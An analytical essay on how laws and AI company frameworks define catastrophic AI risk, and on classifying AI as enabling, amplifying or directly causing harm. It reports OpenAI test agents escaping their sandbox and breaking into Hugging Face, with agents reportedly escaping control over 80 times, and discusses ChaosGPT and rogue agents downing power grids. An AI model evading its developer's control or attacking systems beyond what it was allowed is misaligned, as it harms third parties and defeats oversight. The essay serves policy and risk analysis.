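OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, from 2023, used the term "catastrophic risk" and referred to harm to "many individuals" without specifying how many. Under the current framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. In biology, High means the model gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

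Anthropic used nearly the same figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation that an AI model "directly caused" and that would not have happened otherwise, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic must have meant "directly" fairly loosely, because it listed help with biological weapons as an example. A literal reading might exclude that case, since the direct cause would be the terrorist who used the model's advice.

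Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, bases its thresholds on what a model could do. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A higher one covers models that could help better-resourced teams whose weapons could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. Anthropic also has a sabotage threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could, by sabotage, make a later global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. The sabotage threshold is closer to Bostrom's thinking than anything in the statutes, because a model could cross it before anyone had died.

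The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also uses "severe harm" but attaches no number to it. The company defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra safeguards might pose a heightened risk of such harm. For weapons, a model reaches the level if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without the model. Added harm is a sensible measure, but outsiders cannot check whether Google DeepMind has calculated it correctly or tell how much harm counts as severe.

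A company's definition of catastrophe is now a weaker guide to when it would pause development. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. However, SB 53 has given company frameworks some legal weight, because a large developer must now comply with the one it publishes. The developer can't simply reuse its own threshold, because a framework that began at thousands of deaths would miss most of the range that California requires it to cover.

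### One outbreak under every definition

Suppose a small group releases a modified virus in Europe and North America. It kills 300,000 people and costs $400 billion, mostly in medical care and lost output. Investigators find that a frontier model gave the group expert help in making the virus, and that no comparable help was publicly available.

| Definition | Threshold | Link to AI | Does the outbreak qualify? |
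|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2022 | Significant harm to civilisation worldwide | None needed | Doubtful |
| California, SB 53 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property lost | Expert help with a weapon, and a material contribution | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Yes, once in force |
| EU AI Act and Code | Significant impact on the EU; no number | Specific to the most capable models | Almost certainly |
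| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Would not have occurred without the model | Only if the group needed the model |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Catastrophic damage; at the higher level, far beyond Covid-19 | Significant help with a weapon | Lower level yes, higher level no |
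| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Severe harm; no number | Uplift that adds expected harm | Very probably |

The outbreak would kill about 0.004 per cent of humanity. That falls in the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic left undecided, and well below every other scholarly threshold based on deaths. It's also doubtful whether the outbreak would meet the US Act's definition. The Act lists severe global pandemics as a threat, but it's debatable whether even Covid-19, which killed more than 20 times as many people by the official count, set back civilisation. However, the outbreak would easily qualify as a "catastrophic incident", the Act's lesser category for disasters that cause extraordinary casualties or disruption in an area.

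The outbreak's deaths alone would meet the definition in California's SB 53. The $400 billion might not, because the law counts damage to property, and hospital bills and lost wages are not obviously property damage. OpenAI's definition counts economic damage in general, so the $400 billion alone would meet it.

Whether these definitions cover the outbreak depends more on the model's role than on the death toll. If the group could have found the same instructions in a library, the outbreak would fall outside California's definition, and probably OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as well, even though 300,000 people would still have died. If the virus had escaped by accident from a laboratory doing vaccine research, there would have been no weapon, so California's first kind of conduct would not apply. The European code covers accidents as well as attacks.

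Most of these definitions are also meant for use before any outbreak. For example, a company tests a model, finds that it could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and adds safeguards before releasing it. After an outbreak, SB 53 would require the developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but investigators might need months to learn that a model had been involved.

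### Why the thresholds are so low

The scholars' thresholds are too high to be of much use to a regulator. If California's duties applied only to risks of killing a tenth of humanity, a company could comply without planning for anything smaller, and courts might no longer exist by the time anyone could prove that the threshold had been crossed. California's legislators said they wanted timely reports so that the government could respond if dangerous capabilities emerged, which requires a threshold low enough to be crossed while there is still time to act.

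Small disasters and very large ones can also start in the same way. A model might help one attacker release a germ that kills 60 people and another release a germ that kills 60 million. The difference could be how easily each germ spreads or how fast health officials react, neither of which the developer controls. SB 53 instead applies to whether the model helps the attackers, which the developer does control.

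Some definitions of catastrophe would also be harder to apply in court than others. Lawyers can count deaths and add up losses, although showing how much a model contributed will be harder. To prove that an event had set back human civilisation, they would need an agreed account of civilisation's normal course. That difficulty probably explains why the broadest definition appears in the Act that asks officials for a report.

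An event that seriously injures 51 people would not be a catastrophe in Bostrom's or Baum's sense. A single airliner crash can kill several times that number. Using the same word for events of such different sizes can mislead people. Someone who reads that a company has found a "catastrophic risk" in its model may imagine the end of the world when the company means something on the scale of a hotel fire. A politician who hears that the state already regulates catastrophic AI risk may assume that somebody is closely examining the risk of extinction, when developers could be spending most of their effort on much smaller events.

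A defender of SB 53 can reply that lawmakers often define words for the purposes of a statute, and that this threshold marks only where the duties begin. A threshold of more than 50 deaths still covers a disaster that kills a billion people. The duties are also fairly light, since the law requires companies to plan, publish and report but doesn't prohibit any model.

That seems right as a defence of the policy, but it doesn't explain why the word had to be "catastrophic". New York's original term, "critical harm", was a better name for an event of this size. The state then adopted the more alarming term while roughly halving the number of casualties required, evidently to match California.

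A permanent dictatorship that took power without a massacre or much damage to property might never meet California's test. Harm that builds up slowly might not meet it either. For example, a model that helped with 10,000 separate frauds could cause billions of dollars of losses without any single fraud coming near the threshold. The EU's references to fundamental rights and society as a whole could more easily cover both cases, but they are much harder to apply.

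### California's suit against OpenAI

The best-known AI incident so far did not meet California's threshold, even though that threshold is low. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Their conduct fits SB 53's definition well, since they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight. But nobody is known to have been hurt, and no one has reported property losses near $1 billion.

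KQED found that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, partly because of an exemption for safety evaluations. As written, the exemption covers only models that deceive their developer during a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking ability. The absence of large-scale harm was probably a more important reason.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but by August it was asking the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

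On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which forbids unfair competition, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the same two claims. Neither the title page nor the opening pages of the complaint mention SB 53. But section 17200 covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so state lawyers could in principle use it to argue that a company had broken SB 53.

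The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", a figure that comes from OpenAI telling the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

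Some of these allegations resemble duties in SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The older laws may have been easier to use. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, so the state can argue its case without showing that 50 people were at risk of death or serious injury. The state is asking for court orders, the return of money gained unlawfully, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

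In a separate complaint that does concern SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the complaint in September in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. Failing to publish the assessments would breach the law even if no one was harmed, because the duty to publish applies when a company releases a model.

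In response to Bonta's suit, OpenAI said that it takes misalignment seriously and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported the filing.

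## How to tell enabling, amplifying and directly causing apart

The Hugging Face break-in looks like a small case of AI directly causing harm. The agents carried out the attack themselves, and nobody is known to have wanted them to attack another company. But people were breaking into computers long before AI agents existed, so we could also say AI amplified an old danger. OpenAI was also testing the agents' hacking ability at the time, so a person had asked for some kind of hacking. To classify a case like this, we need clear tests and a rule for when their results conflict.

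### Three tests

We can ask whether a person intended the harm, whether the danger would exist without AI, and whose action came last before the harm. In clear cases the answers are:

| Role | Did a person intend the harm? | Would the danger exist without AI? | Whose action came last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling | Yes | Not from these people | Usually a person's |
| Amplifying | Sometimes | Yes, but smaller or less likely | Often a person's |
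| Directly causing | No | Not in this form | The AI system's |

Enabling and directly causing differ in where the harmful objective comes from, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines. When a terrorist uses a model to design a virus, the objective is the terrorist's, and the model enables the harm, perhaps by doing exactly what its user asks. An agent that shuts down a power grid because that helps it finish an unrelated task causes the harm directly, since no person had a harmful aim.

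People can also be responsible for harm they didn't intend. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post about how incentives contribute to AI risk, gives a scale borrowed from law. Its levels are wanting the harm, knowing it will follow, knowing it might, failing to foresee it when one should have, and being unable to foresee it. It seems sensible to count harm as intended if somebody wanted it or knew it would follow. A company that releases an agent knowing that it might escape is reckless. If the agent then kills people, the company can be to blame, but the AI system has still directly caused the deaths, because the role describes how the harm happened.

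Whether a danger exists without AI depends on how broadly we describe it, so it's more useful to ask what a particular group could do without AI. Bioterrorism already exists, so if we asked about bioterrorism in general, any model that helped a terrorist would be amplifying the danger, and almost nothing would count as enabling it. If a group with no training in biology uses AI to make a virus that it could never have made alone, AI has enabled the attack. AI has only amplified the danger if it helps a state laboratory with decades of experience make the same virus slightly faster. Many groups fall somewhere between these two, so there is no sharp line between enabling and amplifying.

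Whether anyone intended the harm should take priority over who acted last, because directly causing covers only harm that no person intended. The last action is usually the easiest to identify, but it can mislead. If a president orders a nuclear launch because an AI system reported an attack that wasn't happening, the president acts last, and someone who looked only at the order would miss the AI's role.

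By these tests, the agents directly caused the Hugging Face break-in, and AI has also amplified the general danger of hacking. Both can be true because the first claim is about only one attack.

### What counts as a cause

All three roles assume that AI caused at least some of the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* splits legal causation into two questions: which conditions were causes in fact, and where responsibility for their effects should end. The standards of but-for causation and material contribution help answer the first question, and proximate cause sets the limit on responsibility.

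Under the but-for standard, AI caused a disaster if the disaster wouldn't have happened without it. This is probably what most people mean by "caused", but it gives odd results when there is a substitute. Suppose a terrorist gets instructions from one company's model and could have got equally good ones from a rival's. Removing either model alone wouldn't prevent the attack, so neither is a but-for cause, even though AI as a whole is.

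Under the material contribution standard, AI caused the disaster if its contribution was more than trivial. The terrorist's model now counts as a cause, and so does a model that saved an expert six months on an attack that would have succeeded anyway. But people use AI for so much that a loose version of this standard would make it a cause of nearly everything, much as electricity is.

Proximate cause limits responsibility to harms that are closely enough connected to the defendant's conduct. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) describes it as a test of whether the harm was a foreseeable consequence of that conduct. Writers on AI risk sometimes use the term differently, to mean the last cause. An attacker's decision doesn't necessarily free the developer from liability. Most American courts would hold someone liable for carelessly enabling another person's crime if the crime was reasonably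 foreseeable, though it's uncertain how they will treat AI developers.

| Case | But-for cause? | Material contribution? | Proximate cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a virus and could not have done so without AI | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the developer could foresee the misuse |
| An expert makes the same virus six months sooner | Only of the timing | Yes | Possibly |
| AI makes submarines easier to find, and a frightened government strikes first | Hard to know | Probably | Probably not |
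| An agent shuts down hospitals against its developer's wishes | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer could foresee it |

The last row is surprising because it might be hardest to hold anyone legally responsible in the cases where the AI system did the most. A short article on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) treats misalignment as a difficult case but malfunctions as an easy one, because a developer should expect damage when a system breaks. The underlying problem, as Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents*, is that agents make decisions their developers neither programmed nor entirely foresaw. I doubt that unforeseeability will remain much of an excuse, since a developer that has lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing can hardly call the next escape unforeseeable.

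The choice of standard also changes how many attacks are attributed to AI. Suppose ten groups would carry out attacks without AI, but twenty do so with it, and all twenty use an AI model. AI caused ten attacks under the but-for standard and may have caused all twenty under the material contribution standard. Investigators might not be able to tell which ten would have happened anyway.

Kasirzadeh (2024) objects in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that Anthropic's 2023 standard, "directly caused by an AI model", can exclude whole kinds of catastrophe. An arms race over AI might make war more likely without any model directly causing it. Several models might also do together what none of them could do alone, and testing them one at a time would miss that danger.

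The but-for standard seems right for estimating risk, provided we apply it to the whole world and not to one disaster at a time. This means comparing how often global catastrophes would happen with and without AI.

### A simple model of the risk

A catastrophe has to start, and then it has to become global. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the initiating event and its spread as separate steps that each need their own evidence, though they don't put numbers on either. With numbers, the simplest version is:

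Yearly rate of global catastrophe = sum over all hazards of (rate at which the hazard begins × chance that it becomes global)

Suppose somebody deliberately releases a dangerous pathogen once a century on average, and one release in ten becomes a global catastrophe. That hazard adds 1% × 10% = 0.1% to the yearly risk of a global catastrophe. We do the same for nuclear war, natural pandemics and every other hazard, and add up the results. If one hazard sets off another, as when a war causes an epidemic, we count the catastrophe once, under the hazard that started it.

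Enabling makes deliberate attacks start more often, because more people can carry them out. Amplifying can make an existing hazard more likely to start or more likely to grow once it has started. For example, AI could make a war more likely to start by giving leaders less time to think, or make an outbreak more likely to spread by filling the internet with false medical advice. Direct causation adds a new kind of catastrophe to the total risk, one that AI systems start on their own.

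AI can also reduce these numbers. A model that helps scientists develop vaccines faster would lower the chance that an outbreak becomes global, whoever or whatever started it. The total depends on AI's net effect, which could in principle be a reduction.

This model is crude. It counts all global catastrophes equally, whether they kill ten million people or everyone. *Dark Speculation* (2025) warns that different kinds of AI disaster, such as energy system failures and releases of new pathogens, may have quite different distributions of losses, and that these distributions are unknown. The model also assumes that a catastrophe has a definite beginning, which isn't true of every scenario.

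### Why the shares add up to more than the whole

Suppose that AI enables more releases of dangerous pathogens, doubling the rate from 1 to 2 per cent a year. Suppose it also amplifies the harm by raising the chance that each release becomes global from 10 to 15 per cent. The yearly risk of a global catastrophe would then triple, from 0.1% (1% × 10%) to 0.3% (2% × 15%). Over a century, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would rise from about 10 per cent to about 26 per cent.

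We can try to measure how much each role contributes to the increase by removing one at a time. Without the enabling, the risk would fall to 1% × 15% = 0.15%, a reduction of 0.15 percentage points. Without the amplifying, it would fall to 2% × 10% = 0.2%, a reduction of 0.10 points. These reductions add up to 0.25 points, which is more than the 0.20 points AI added.

It's easier to see what has happened if we imagine 10,000 years at these rates, with 30 catastrophes on average:

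- 10 would have happened without AI;
- 10 happen only because of enabling;
- 5 happen only because of amplifying;
- 5 need both, because AI made the attack possible and also made it spread.

Removing either role prevents the last five, so we count them in full under both. It is therefore correct to say that enabling accounts for three quarters of the added risk and that amplifying accounts for half, even though the shares add up to 125 per cent.

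One way to make the shares add up to the total is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each role's effect over every order in which the roles could be introduced. Enabling adds 0.10 points if it comes before amplifying and 0.15 if it comes after, so its share is 0.125. Amplifying likewise gets 0.075, and the total is 0.20. But this is a convention for dividing credit, and neither share measures how much the risk would fall if we removed that role.

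The reductions in risk are more useful for deciding what to do, but they depend on what else has been done. Once we have eliminated enabling, eliminating amplifying lowers the risk by only another 0.05 percentage points. It might also help to ignore the roles altogether. Better vaccines and disease monitoring that halved the chance of an outbreak becoming global would cut the risk from 0.3 to 0.15 per cent, as much as eliminating enabling would, and would also prevent some catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI.

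The overlap arises because enabling and amplifying affect the same hazard. If AI enabled only biological attacks and amplified only the danger of nuclear war, we could add the two increases, but different hazards affect the same hospitals, governments and power supplies. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that expected losses from different sources add up, but that analysts have to estimate each loss with the others present. Experts who estimate AI's share of total risk face the same difficulty, because they have to decide how to classify catastrophes that need more than one cause.

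### Other ways of dividing the risks

Several researchers have classified AI risks differently, and each scheme brings out something that is easy to miss with the three roles.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to the common division of AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argue that people who use it tend to look only at the last step before the harm, where someone misused the system or the system malfunctioned. They add a structural perspective, which concerns how a technology changes people's situation and incentives. Their example is the European railways before the First World War, which nobody misused and which worked as intended. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and this helped turn a crisis into a war.

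The submarine case in the table above is their AI example of this. If AI helps one state find another's missile submarines, the second state may strike first in a crisis because it fears losing its ability to retaliate. AI would have made the war more likely, even if no AI systems were involved in it. We can call this amplifying, but we can't tell from the label where to intervene. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest thinking of an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set it off. Similarly, replacing a reckless leader won't help much if any leader in the same position would feel the same pressure.

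Incentives also affect how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her in time to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. They also found that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. The car's behaviour was the last step before the death, but the pressure on the engineers is a more useful explanation.

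*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues that structure is a perspective we can take on any risk. If so, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, though we can still ask how much changing the incentives would reduce a particular risk. I think the same is largely true of amplifying, and the 125 per cent figure is some evidence for this.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, divide the risks by four sources: malicious use, competition between companies or countries, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs that people cannot control. This division helps to identify who could have prevented a disaster. In one of their fictional stories, a biotechnology company shares a model with approved researchers, someone leaks it, and an extremist group uses it to design a virus that kills millions. Under the three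 roles, this is a case of enabling. The four sources identify both malice and a security failure, which the company could have fixed without knowing that the extremists existed. However, they don't show how much of the danger would exist without AI.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a similar scheme, dividing AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks by who or what is mainly responsible. It calls competition, accidents and corporate indifference "risk amplifiers" because they make AI risks worse, whereas amplifying here means that AI makes other dangers worse. It also cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which didn't fit neatly into one category.

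*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* avoids single categories by describing each risk along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether someone means to cause the harm;
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful;
- entity: whether people, AI systems or both are the source;
- polarity: whether one agent or many are involved;
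- linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or interact;
- reach: whether the harm falls on those directly involved or on outsiders;
- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or an effect of an effect.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* then traces a path from hazard to event to harm for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden and gradual loss of control, environmental damage, and geopolitical conflict. In the path for a biological attack, a person uses a design tool to make and release a pathogen that causes mass casualties, so a safeguard could limit the tool or help contain the outbreak. The path for geopolitical conflict begins with a race to develop AI, and almost any event could trigger the war. Diplomacy might do more to prevent that war than safeguards on a model, which would do little.

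The dimensions are most useful for showing that two risks with the same role need different responses, but some of the ratings are debatable. For example, the paper rates the reach of weapons of mass destruction as internal, although most victims of an engineered pandemic would have no connection to the attack. It acknowledges that its dimensions are subjective and doesn't estimate any probabilities.

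*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts the risks by how advanced the AI is and argues that different types of catastrophe dominate at different levels. If this is right, which of AI's roles matters most (enabling, amplifying or directly causing) may change over the next ten years.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

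The three roles also don't distinguish sudden catastrophes from gradual ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which an extremely capable AI system abruptly causes extinction or unrecoverable decline, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse.

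Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure what to believe, surveillance has spread, and criminals routinely hack household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and the distrust caused by propaganda makes order harder to restore. Governments struggling with crises at home can't coordinate a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

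Decisive and accumulative catastrophes differ in how they start, spread and develop. A decisive catastrophe starts with one system whose influence reaches almost everywhere, and each gain in its power makes the next easier. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many systems, each affecting part of society, and becomes dangerous as their effects combine. In the 2040 story, AI may enable, amplify and directly cause harm, but no single application of it would be an existential threat by itself.

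In the rate model, the accumulative process raises the chance that a hazard becomes global, for many hazards at once. A cyberattack that causes a week of disruption in one decade might cause a collapse in another, and investigators who examined only the attack would miss most of the explanation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that gradual harms from everyday use of AI are harder to recognise and attribute.

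Some gradual scenarios don't need a trigger. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) relates the accumulative hypothesis to a possibility that Bostrom raised in 2002, in which humanity's potential or core values slowly erode. If people lost control of their institutions this way, there might never be a year in which a catastrophe began, and the rate model wouldn't count the loss. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore add a separate term to the calculation for permanent losses that occur without a catastrophe.

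Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described because they contain only feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or privacy may organise, vote, strike or boycott, which Jedlička thinks could slow or reverse the process, or turn it into open conflict. This criticism seems mostly right about the 2040 story. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and mentions citizens resisting surveillance, but in that example their resistance leads governments to increase surveillance. A convincing version would have to explain why opposition keeps failing for years in many countries at once.

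Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity losing its future, and replies that today's world is much more closely connected, as Covid-19 showed. But Covid-19 is much stronger evidence that trouble can spread quickly than that the damage would be permanent.

### A terrorist releases an AI agent

Hendrycks and colleagues describe ChaosGPT, an open-source project that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 into an agent a month after the model's release and instructed it to "destroy humanity". The agent gathered information about nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it couldn't make long-term plans or hack computers. Suppose a terrorist gave the same instruction to a far more capable agent, which then shut down power grids around the world.

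This is enabling, because the terrorist intended the harm and couldn't have caused it alone, even though the AI system acted last and without help. *Acting with AI* (2026) takes a compatible view of legal responsibility. It argues that an AI system's autonomy doesn't break the chain of human accountability, and that one party needn't bear all the blame, since courts already know how to divide liability. A court could hold both the terrorist and a careless developer responsible.

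The answer would be different if the terrorist had wanted to black out one city and the agent had gone on to attack every continent for reasons of its own. AI would then have enabled the blackout and directly caused the rest. The answer would also be different if the person who released the agent had meant no harm. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that some people may free AI systems because they believe AI deserves rights, or because they want it to develop as fast as possible. If a catastrophe followed, AI would have directly caused it, even though a person had deliberately given up control.

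The classification matters less once the agent is loose. Before then, a developer can refuse dangerous requests or restrict access to the model. Afterwards, arresting the terrorist won't stop the agent, so defenders would have to find its copies and cut off its computing power, just as they would if it had escaped on its own.

### A faulty warning system starts a war

Suppose an AI system mistakes a satellite launch for a nuclear attack, and a president who trusts it orders retaliation. The AI has amplified an existing danger, since a false alarm could have started a nuclear war long before AI, as the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995 shows. A careless use of the intention test would suggest enabling, because the president meant to kill a great many people, but the president already had the weapons and wanted to use them only because of the error. If the system had launched the missiles itself,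 it would have directly caused this war while also amplifying the general danger of accidental war.

The competency dimension helps distinguish these cases. The terrorist's agent is dangerous because it works, so making it more capable would increase the danger. A more accurate warning system might prevent the other case, which results from the system's failure.

An AI warning system that raises fewer false alarms might still increase the risk of nuclear war if leaders trust it more. Suppose the old system produced a serious false alarm in 2 per cent of years, and leaders were sceptical enough that only 1 per cent of those alarms would lead to war. The yearly risk is then 0.02 per cent. The AI system halves the rate of false alarms to 1 per cent, but because leaders trust it more, 3 per cent of them would lead to war, and the risk rises to 0.03 per cent. If leaders had remained as sceptical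 as before, the risk would have fallen to 0.01 per cent. AI would then have made nuclear war less likely, but it could still be the but-for cause of a war that did happen, because the old system might not have raised a false alarm on that occasion.

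## The view that AI's main danger is what it lets people do

Attacks meant to kill as many people as possible are rare, on one view partly because nearly all of the few people who want to carry one out lack the skill. AI could supply that skill cheaply to anyone who asks, so more of them could try, and one success might be enough for a catastrophe. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that renting a powerful model "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". The Lancet Commission put malicious AI in the top level of its pyramid for much the same reason.

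In another version of the view, the danger can come from people who don't want mass death. A small group could use AI to seize a state, because it would no longer need the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials.

### Why one person might be enough

Bostrom gives the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that greatly improves human welfare, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if anyone had been able to build one at home from ordinary materials, because a ban wouldn't have stopped everybody. They turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, but physicists didn't know how hard until they had done much of the work.

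The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that for almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, a small fraction of people would choose it.

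Some simple arithmetic shows why such a small fraction could matter:

Expected successes = people with the motive × share with the skill × yearly chance that a skilled person succeeds × years

Suppose 600 people in the world have the motive, one in 10,000 of them has the skill, and a skilled person has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding each year. Over a century that gives 0.06 expected successes, or about a 6 per cent chance of at least one. If AI gave the skill to one in 100 of the same people, the expected number would be six, and at least one success would be almost certain.

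Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The number of people with the motive is especially uncertain. David Manheim, a risk researcher interviewed by Transformer, thinks we should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. Motive and skill may also be linked. Someone with the patience to spend years learning virology may be less likely than average to want to kill strangers, and AI could weaken that link by removing the need for years of study. But a long and dangerous project still takes patience, even with good advice. And "one success" is enough only if the attack spreads worldwide, which is a separate question.

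Bostrom concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Policing on that scale would probably involve watching nearly everybody, and such surveillance would be very useful to an aspiring dictator.

### A cult with money and intent

Both sides of the argument cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes how the cult failed to make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties despite its impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American military bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. The toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 members released anthrax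 over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve gas, on three Tokyo commuter lines, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Several biosecurity specialists raised the case with The Irish Times for *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led CNAS's study of the cult's weapons work, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). At its launch he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained person can make a chemical weapon by following the recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

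Rosenau takes the failure as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had claimed. Someone worried about AI can reply that Aum lacked only competent advice. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult, and a group that persistent might correct one mistake after another if it had an expert adviser available at any hour. However, if Danzig is right about what the cult lacked, written advice might have solved only part of the problem. Written instructions seem to help most with chemical weapons, which don't spread from person to person, so even a far more successful sarin attack would not have been a global catastrophe.

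### Biology on paper

Much of the concern about AI and biology comes from models' scores on written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio released in 2025. It has 322 questions about finding and fixing problems in experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. SecureBio gave portions of the test to three dozen leading virologists, who averaged 22 per cent. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of the experts on questions in their own specialties. More recent models have scored between 55 and 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

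The danger depends on how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other tools, which researchers call uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on several written biology tests. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 per cent with only the internet and over 17 per cent with AI. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, seems to be a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two percentages is nearer 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices with AI averaged 28 per cent and the others 5 per cent.

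The one exception was a set of long-form virology tasks, on which novices with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it scored 58 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The exception matters because making a weapon is probably more like a long task than a list of short questions.

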